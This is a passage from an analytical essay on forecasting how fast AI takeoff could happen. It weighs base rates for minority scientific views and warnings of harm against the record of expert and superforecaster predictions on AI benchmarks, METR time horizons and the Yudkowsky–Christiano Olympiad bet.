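Having a known mechanism doesn't separate the minority positions that proved right from those that proved wrong either. Nobody in the 1920s could explain what might push a continent through solid rock, and Bretz couldn't initially say where so much water had come from. Duesberg proposed a mechanism, but it was wrong. Wegener's theory arguably had a gap, whereas cold fusion contradicted well-tested physics, but that distinction became clear only after geologists had found the missing explanation for drift. Leading geophysicists of Wegener's day insisted that drift contradicted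 physics too.

Early evidence can also look stronger in hindsight. According to the abstract of a 2004 lecture, published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, most scientists dismissed continental drift despite "overwhelming evidence in its favour". Yet much of the evidence that persuaded geologists came from surveys of the ocean floor decades later. One useful warning sign from the lecture is when critics scorn research they have never studied in detail. Forecasters can learn little from such a rejection about whether the claim is true.

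The strength of a field's reaction is another doubtful sign of whether a minority claim is right. Alexander suggested in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (Slate Star Codex) that specialists tend to refute crackpots angrily but greet respectable contrarians with something close to boredom. But geologists attacked both Wegener and Bretz, and Alexander noted that astronomers ignore some complete cranks. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi 2012) found that papers that attract formal published criticism go on to collect more citations than others. In one physics journal, 15% of criticized papers were among the most cited 5%. Criticism is therefore a sign that scientists consider a claim important, but an important claim can still be wrong, as cold fusion was.

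### What could have separated them in advance

Replication is the best of the early signs. Within a year or two of the cold fusion announcement, many laboratories had tried to reproduce the result, nearly all had failed, and most of those that reported success had withdrawn their claims. By contrast, other doctors looked for Warren and Marshall's bacteria and found them. When Oswald Avery's group reported in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, not protein, microbiologists soon reproduced the central experiment in other species. Anyone following these disputes could have seen the difference long before the textbooks changed.

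A lack of replication counts against a claim only if people have tried to replicate it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi's team might have split the atom without realising it. Physicists ignored her, and nobody discovered nuclear fission for another four years. Bretz proposed an ice-age flood, which geologists couldn't repeat in a laboratory, so he had to wait much longer for independent evidence to accumulate.

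A second sign is how a dissenter responds to new evidence. After blood banks began screening for HIV, AIDS cases among people receiving transfusions dropped suddenly, as expected if the virus causes the disease. The drop is very hard to explain if drugs cause it, but Duesberg kept his view. Bretz's position became easier to defend when geologists found the source of the water that his critics had said was missing. A forecaster who checks on a dispute every few years can see which side keeps explaining away new results.

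Hook uses the biologist Gunther Stent's idea of premature discovery to explain why scientists resist even correct claims. A claim is premature if nobody can connect it to accepted knowledge by a simple series of logical steps. Hook thinks the early scepticism about Noddack's claim and Warren and Marshall's was defensible until later work supported them, because scientists who took every premature claim seriously would be overwhelmed. The chemist Michael Polanyi even defended his colleagues for rejecting one of his own theories, which later proved correct. If Hook and Polanyi are right, early rejection is fairly weak evidence against a claim, because premature claims are rejected whether they are true or false. Rejection that continues for several years after scientists have examined the evidence counts for much more.

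Dissenters who win are also often only partly right. Alexander observes that people willing to challenge a field where it is wrong tend to challenge it where it is right too. The science writer Gary Taubes criticized standard advice about dietary fat, and nutrition science has since moved some way towards his view. But his main theory, that low-carbohydrate diets could solve the obesity epidemic, has held up poorly. Similarly, someone who expects takeoff within weeks could be right that it will be faster than most experts expect and still be wrong by several years.

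### How far the record applies to takeoff

Takeoff differs from these disputes in ways that should change the base rate, though not all in the same direction. The majority on takeoff is much weaker than the ones Vickers has in mind. Nobody could get 95% of AI experts to call any forecast of takeoff's length an established fact, and they have no settled theory to derive one from. Scientific American reports that complete reversals are rare in science and occur mostly in young fields with few researchers, whose instruments have only just become good enough to test their assumptions, or where politics has become involved. The study of takeoff is young and small, and governments and companies have a lot at stake in it. Its majority should therefore be wrong more often than Alexander's 1% to 4%.

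AI has already had one such reversal. In the 1960s, researchers published thousands of papers on the perceptron, a simple learning machine that some expected to rival human intelligence. Enthusiasm collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that it couldn't do certain basic tasks. But perceptrons slowly developed into the neural networks that underlie today's language models. This vindicated the people who persisted with the idea, though not the original predictions. Within a few decades, the field had been too optimistic about perceptrons and then too dismissive of them.

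The history of AI risk shows that a neglected idea can become respectable fairly quickly, but it doesn't show that the idea was right, because a field can agree that a danger is worth studying without yet knowing whether it is real. Alexander recalls that around 2007 no recognised AI experts were seriously worried about the risk, though hardly any had considered the question and rejected it. Within about ten years of Nick Bostrom's early writing on the subject, prominent researchers had taken it up, and Alexander thought nobody could still defend the claim that there was a consensus against taking the risk seriously.

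Takeoff is also a future event, whereas Wegener and Duesberg made claims about how the world already was. Geologists could keep collecting evidence about the continents, but the decisive evidence about takeoff speed will come from takeoff itself. Until then, forecasts can be tested only on intermediate steps, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. A forecaster can also understand the process correctly but get the timing wrong. Wegener would still have been right if the continents moved at half the speed he thought, but someone who predicts a six-month takeoff is wrong if it lasts three years.

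In 2022, the median AI researcher put the chance of a rapid takeoff at 10%, so a rapid takeoff would not have proved that researcher wrong. It is more useful to compare the two sides' explanations. The majority might think that shortages of hardware and data will probably slow progress, while the outlier thinks that AI research can accelerate without more hardware. The base rate should be the chance that the outlier's explanation is correct.

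### A starting range

A forecaster can estimate that chance by multiplying the probability that the majority account is wrong by the probability that the outlier view is right if the majority is wrong. No study measures either probability for takeoff, so the inputs below are judgements informed by the counts above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority account is wrong | 5% | 12% | 25% |
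| This outlier's share of that chance | One-third | 40% | One-half |
| Chance that the outlier's account is right | About 2% | About 5% | About 12% |

The low figure of 5% is a little above Alexander's highest estimate, because his conditions were strict and takeoff is less settled than the theories he counted. The middle figure is close to the rate in cancer medicine and to the 13% of trials in which an established medical practice failed and a later review confirmed the failure. The high figure is roughly the rate of reversals before confirmation by a later review. The shares assume two or three serious alternatives to the majority account. Takeoff has at least two, because some outliers expect a sudden jump and others expect bottlenecks to last for decades, and both can't be right.

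It is therefore reasonable to start by giving a careful outlier on either side about a 2% to 12% chance of being right. The person's argument or record could then justify moving well outside that range. A crank with no clear argument should start far lower, since hundreds of cranks share the same small probability. A broad claim, such as that takeoff will be faster than most experts expect, should start higher than a narrow one, such as that it will last less than a month.

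The upper end assumes that experts on takeoff are wrong no more often than doctors whose practices reach a randomized trial. The takeoff experts may be wrong more often, because they have never observed a takeoff, while doctors see patients every day. If the majority account has a 40% chance of being wrong and the outlier view gets half of that probability, the starting figure rises to 20%. But a forecaster who uses that 40% figure is treating the majority view as hardly worth deferring to, and should have evidence for this from the experts' forecasting record.

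The range also differs from the probability of fast takeoff. A forecaster who gives the outlier's account a 5% chance of being right still has to combine that figure with the probability the majority already gives to fast takeoff. The calculation is in a later chapter.

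## How often minority warnings of harm proved right

Many experts with outlier views on takeoff also warn of danger. Someone who expects AI to far surpass human experts within months usually thinks this could go very badly and wants people to prepare. Warnings of harm differ from claims about continental drift or stomach bacteria, so they need their own reference class.

One difference is that more people have a stake in the answer. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. Other businesses profit from exaggerated dangers. Knowledge Problem's *How Fear Affects Policy* describes security companies selling expensive technology to politicians who are afraid of looking soft on terrorism. An AI company could have both motives,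 because it may want to impress investors with AI's enormous power without alarming regulators about its dangers.

A warning can also prevent the harm that would have proved it right. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists reported the ozone hole, and governments later banned them by treaty. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite CFCs as a real danger that people averted (*Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*).

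Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings are correct, and people act on half of those in time to prevent the disaster. A historian who counts only the disasters that happened will find 20 and put the success rate at 20%, half the true figure. The chemists' warning about ozone avoided this problem because scientists could confirm it by measuring the damage while it was still limited.

### Two counts of past warnings

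Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a count by the sociologist Allan Mazur. He took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list, and judged each using about 30 more years of evidence. Eighteen of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that came amid other scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference. By these standards, a measurement of how fast AI research is accelerating deserves more attention than an alarming essay. But Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, worked outside any research institution and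 published soon after several other scares, so neither sign is reliable in a single case.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, started from the opposite end. Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to act against dangers that don't exist. The researchers searched the literature for alleged examples, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

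1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the activity did not pose that risk.

Hansen and Tickner relied on international scientific panels where they could, then national bodies, then their own reading of the research. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists all 88 cases, which divide as follows.

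| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

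The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of American corn. Four out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and his colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor argument against precaution. But the figure is low largely because of how they defined a false alarm. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, yet it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.

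The share of warnings that proved right is even more sensitive to the choice of cases. Of the 32 cases the researchers classified as either real risks or false alarms, 28 (88%) were real risks. The share falls to 65% if all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, and to 32% if every case except those 28 was a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that even the 28 are too many, because the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The full list gives him some support, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although US regulators regard it as generally safe. Mazur classes the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner call it undecided.

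Critics of regulation named the cases, so the list is not a fair sample of warnings. More than a quarter came from one source, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The critics were looking for false alarms and should have found plenty, which makes the 28 real risks among their cases more impressive. But regulators had acted on most of these warnings, and they presumably act more often on strong evidence than on weak. The list omits the many warnings that nobody took seriously, and a larger share of those were probably wrong.

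The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm can come from the majority. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a strain of flu similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Leading experts met President Ford and voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. The outliers were the people who thought the danger was overstated. One member of an official advisory committee had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an outbreak, and British researchers who gave six volunteers the virus saw only minor symptoms.

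### Warnings that people ignored

The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) contain 34 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, mercury and tobacco smoke. Only five describe precautionary action. In most of the others, governments and companies ignored early warnings for years, often with many deaths as a result.

These volumes can't show how often warnings prove right, because the editors mostly chose cases where the warnings had already proved right, though a few newer subjects, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, remain unresolved. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that they considered suitable. The case studies are better evidence about delay. Public health policy on smoking caught up with what scientists knew only after about 40 years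 of research and argument, from the 1940s to the 1980s. A warning that officials have rejected for a decade may therefore still be correct, especially if the companies involved control the research.

Mazur's 58% is far above the 2% to 12% starting range for a minority position in science. Much of the gap probably comes from what the warnings claimed and who opposed them. A warning that a chemical harms people can be right even if the harm is small, and many of the warnings in these collections were opposed by companies or officials but did not contradict most experts. The claim that advanced AI could do serious damage is similarly broad, so it deserves a fairly high starting probability. A forecast that takeoff will last less than six months is much narrower and contradicts most experts, so the record of health warnings gives little reason to start it above the 2% to 12% range.

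### Failed and disputed alarms

One of the best-known failed forecasts came from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, because farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice and harvests grew faster than the population.

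Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if warnings like his helped prevent the disaster, because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Plant breeders had also begun developing the new wheat more than 20 years before his book appeared, so the book did not prompt that work. He treated population growth as the only factor that mattered and gave too little weight to people already working on the food supply.

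The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1993, the engineer Peter de Jager was among the few people warning about it publicly. By 1999 most large organisations took the problem seriously, and they spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, little went wrong. ConnectSafely's *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* discusses the episode alongside the Victorian belief that train travel could drive passengers mad.

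That comparison is unfair to the programmers, because the fault was real and some unrepaired systems did break. In Britain, for example, a faulty program miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious failures, but those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. The evidence suggests that de Jager was right about the fault, and that people who expected power grids and banks to collapse were probably wrong even about unrepaired systems.

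Comparing places that prepared with places that didn't is often the best way to judge a warning that people heeded, but it won't help much with takeoff, which would affect everyone at once. Forecasters can instead state in advance what their warning assumes. When the AI Futures Project predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it made an exception for a deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, but the group would need to specify how large a slowdown would excuse a miss. Otherwise it could cite almost any new regulation to explain one.

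### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The closest historical parallel to a takeoff warning came from the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, the process might repeat and grow exponentially. This chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy, perhaps in a bomb. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed large-scale atomic power as "moonshine".

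In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) finds only one other person who thought of a neutron chain reaction in the five years after Szilard did, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Nobody yet knew of an atom that could sustain one. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that other physicists had good reasons for doubt at this stage. Szilard tried several elements without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his secret patent on the idea.

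That same month, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Once the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi still thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* that Fermi's first response to Szilard's concern was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

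Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable forecast, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. His disagreement with Szilard was partly about what to do. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

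In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. If that result was 20 times as likely when a chain reaction was possible as when it was not, someone who started with Fermi's 10% estimate should have raised it to about 69%. Ignoring Szilard could therefore have been reasonable in 1935, but it no longer was by the summer of 1939.

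Szilard was not right about everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned a study to check whether his story was really an example of successful foresight. MIRI's *New report* (2015) confirms that he predicted the chain reaction, the power of the bomb and its possible importance in a war with Germany. But the German programme he feared ended up far behind the American one. The warning that he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 led to an official committee, but it doesn't seem to be why the American project later sped up.

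The sceptics were also right to point to practical obstacles. Separating the right kind of uranium required industry on such a scale that many scientists doubted it could be done. Ord reports that the American programme employed about a thousandth of the country's population at its peak. It succeeded because the government was willing to pay. People who argue that hardware shortages will slow takeoff could similarly be right about the obstacle but underestimate how much others will spend to overcome it.

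Szilard's example shows that a few specialists can foresee a dangerous technology before leading experts accept it. But his warning is famous because it came true, so it can't show how often specialists do this. His main claim was also easier to test than a takeoff forecast, because a laboratory could check within weeks whether a chain reaction was physically possible.

### Whether expert bodies understate danger

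If expert majorities tend to err in one direction, forecasters could correct for it. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists lean toward less alarming forecasts, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They thought scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions because their profession values restraint and critics punish false alarms more than missed dangers.

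In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected the sea to rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also melted much faster than the models predicted. The panel's temperature forecasts were more accurate, and its first report overestimated both warming and sea level rise. Overall, the record shows more underestimates than overestimates, but several of the studies behind this record use much the same data, and most of them include sea level.

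Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, told the researchers that for many scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones they published. He feared that people would stop listening after too many false alarms. In 1992, for example, NASA warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf.

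RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced, arguing that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets fits this explanation well. Its 2007 report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out possible rapid changes in the flow of polar ice because the available models couldn't predict them. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The panel may have wanted to avoid drama, but it may have left out these changes only because it couldn't calculate them.

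The two explanations have different implications for takeoff. If experts avoid dramatic claims, most of them probably underestimate the chance of a fast takeoff, and people who expect one deserve somewhat more weight than people who expect none. If experts leave out whatever is hard to quantify, they could be wrong in either direction. A model of takeoff might omit a sudden insight that makes AI research much easier, but it might also omit political resistance or the time needed to build factories.

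Brysse and colleagues suspected that the bias is stronger in groups that must agree on a text. Surveys such as LEAP collect separate answers, so they may have less of it. Even the IPCC's error on sea level was moderate. By one later estimate, the sea rose about 1.8 times as fast as the panel had projected. Raising the 2022 survey's 10% chance of a rapid takeoff by the same factor would give about 18%. A forecaster would need evidence about AI itself to justify a much higher figure.

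## How majorities and outliers have done on AI forecasts so far

Forecasters can judge AI experts by past predictions about AI as well as by precedents from geology and climate science. Experts, superforecasters and a few well-known outliers made predictions about AI that have since come true or failed. Most of these predictions concern test scores and mathematics, and none concerns takeoff itself. The majority underestimated progress on nearly all of them.

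### The tournament's AI questions

By late 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the 2022 forecasts. It highlighted four AI results. Three were language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

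| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how quickly AI models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 in the experts' favour. If they were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. The experts also did badly, since they thought each result would probably not happen. A harder test comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

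Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress on green technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about their own fields.

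The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which is a large gain. However, two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, also beat the typical participant. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suit simple rules. Even so, anyone who expects a trend in AI to speed up or stall should have to explain why.

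Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the XPT. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest, run by machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. Many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50%. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did in Steinhardt's contests, but less than the forecasters did in the XPT.

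### What the LEAP panel missed

Some of the LEAP panel's forecasts proved wrong much sooner. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

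A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 programming problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, one score shouldn't be given too much weight. But the median was still too low, and a model reached the 2030 figure about five years early.

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is hard to score. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth said 95% and the bottom tenth said 10%.

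A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method.

The 2027 question will still resolve as "no", because the panel's rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. If Clay accepts the solution by then, his Brier score will be 0.36, the median expert's will be 0.64, and anyone who said 10% will get 0.81.

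Many forecasters who gave low answers cited the two-year wait, and some of them may still have expected AI to find a proof in time. Others wrongly argued that language models lacked the creativity for such problems or would need an entirely new architecture.

Mayland's forecast depended mostly on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Forecasters with low estimates tended to ignore this or dismiss it as corporate talk. One of them instead cited Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Hassabis's estimate was off by only a few months, although a competitor solved one first. He had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but he also knew what his researchers were working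 on.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was close to the year-end forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

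METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is normally the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, which is much longer than the length at 80%, so forecasters can't directly compare the working week with the panel's 3.4 hours.

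GPT-5's results allow a rough conversion from horizons at 50% success to horizons at 80%. In August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour week at 50% success becomes about 7 hours at 80%. Extending the Mythos measurement at the reported doubling rate gives about 11 hours. Either way, the panel's medians were probably too low by a factor of two or three. The median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030.

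People who follow these measurements closely were surprised too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March she thought this was far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours on tasks like METR's. November's figure of about a working week is near the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. She may have overcorrected, although she also doubted that METR could find enough long tasks to measure such a horizon.

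The choice of trend mattered more than expertise. When Cotra made her first forecast, the record was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had calculated a faster doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. Continuing that trend for a year would have given about 33 hours, much closer to the November result.

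However, hours of human work are an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters should be wary of treating each doubling in task length as the same amount of progress.

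### Whether the fast side was right about more than tests

AI may have improved so quickly at programming and mathematics because computers can check the answers, which lets developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This works less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). OpenAI reported similarly uneven results in its own research that month. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. People who expected rapid progress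 have not yet been right about judgement, which AI would need to do research without human direction.

Economic forecasts would be a better check than more test scores, but most of the panel's economic questions won't resolve until 2027 or 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and yearly private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Until those questions resolve, nobody can say whether the panel underestimated AI's economic effects as badly as it underestimated AI's test scores.

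The same person can also expect fast progress on one question and slow progress on another. Mayland was well above the median on the Millennium problems, but he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He assumed the share would keep doubling each year, and thought other forecasters gave too little weight to regulation and manufacturing. Superforecasters usually predict less progress than experts, but they expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. A forecaster's success on mathematics is therefore little reason to trust them more about how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

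### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

People have probably argued more about Yudkowsky's record than about any other individual outlier's. By 2022 he was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) agreed that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments. But he thought they should give Yudkowsky's probabilities no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

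Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could rewrite itself, and suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week as a result. AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson had given these more importance, though he didn't foresee modern machine learning either.

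Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Critics replied that this admission was not enough. Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his writing from before 2002, and he had described the 2001 forecast as only a guess. One critic said he could write an equally damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Another argued that a mixed record is to be expected from someone working on a new subject, because people with spotless records have often made no bold claims.

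The objection about selection is a good one. Suppose a determined critic could find several embarrassing predictions in the early writing of 90% of overconfident people and 70% of well-calibrated people who published as much. Finding them in Yudkowsky's writing would then favor overconfidence by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. To learn more, someone would have to compare all his dated predictions, or a random sample of them, with another writer's from the same years.

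Garfinkel later accepted some of the criticism. He wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He also thought he should have defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. But he still saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is.

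That distinction seems right, and it fits what has happened since 2008. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would speed up its own development. He recognised an important process early but was wrong about much of how it would unfold, since the speed-up is happening at a large company with huge data centres, after years of steadily improving products.

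### The Olympiad bet

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements has a clear outcome. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano argued about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

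If we treat the two limits as exact forecasts, the likelihood ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. The table compares Yudkowsky's forecast with others from about the same time, although the XPT's question had slightly different terms.

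| Forecaster | Chance of Olympiad gold | Likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | – |
| XPT experts | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.0 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 7.0 |

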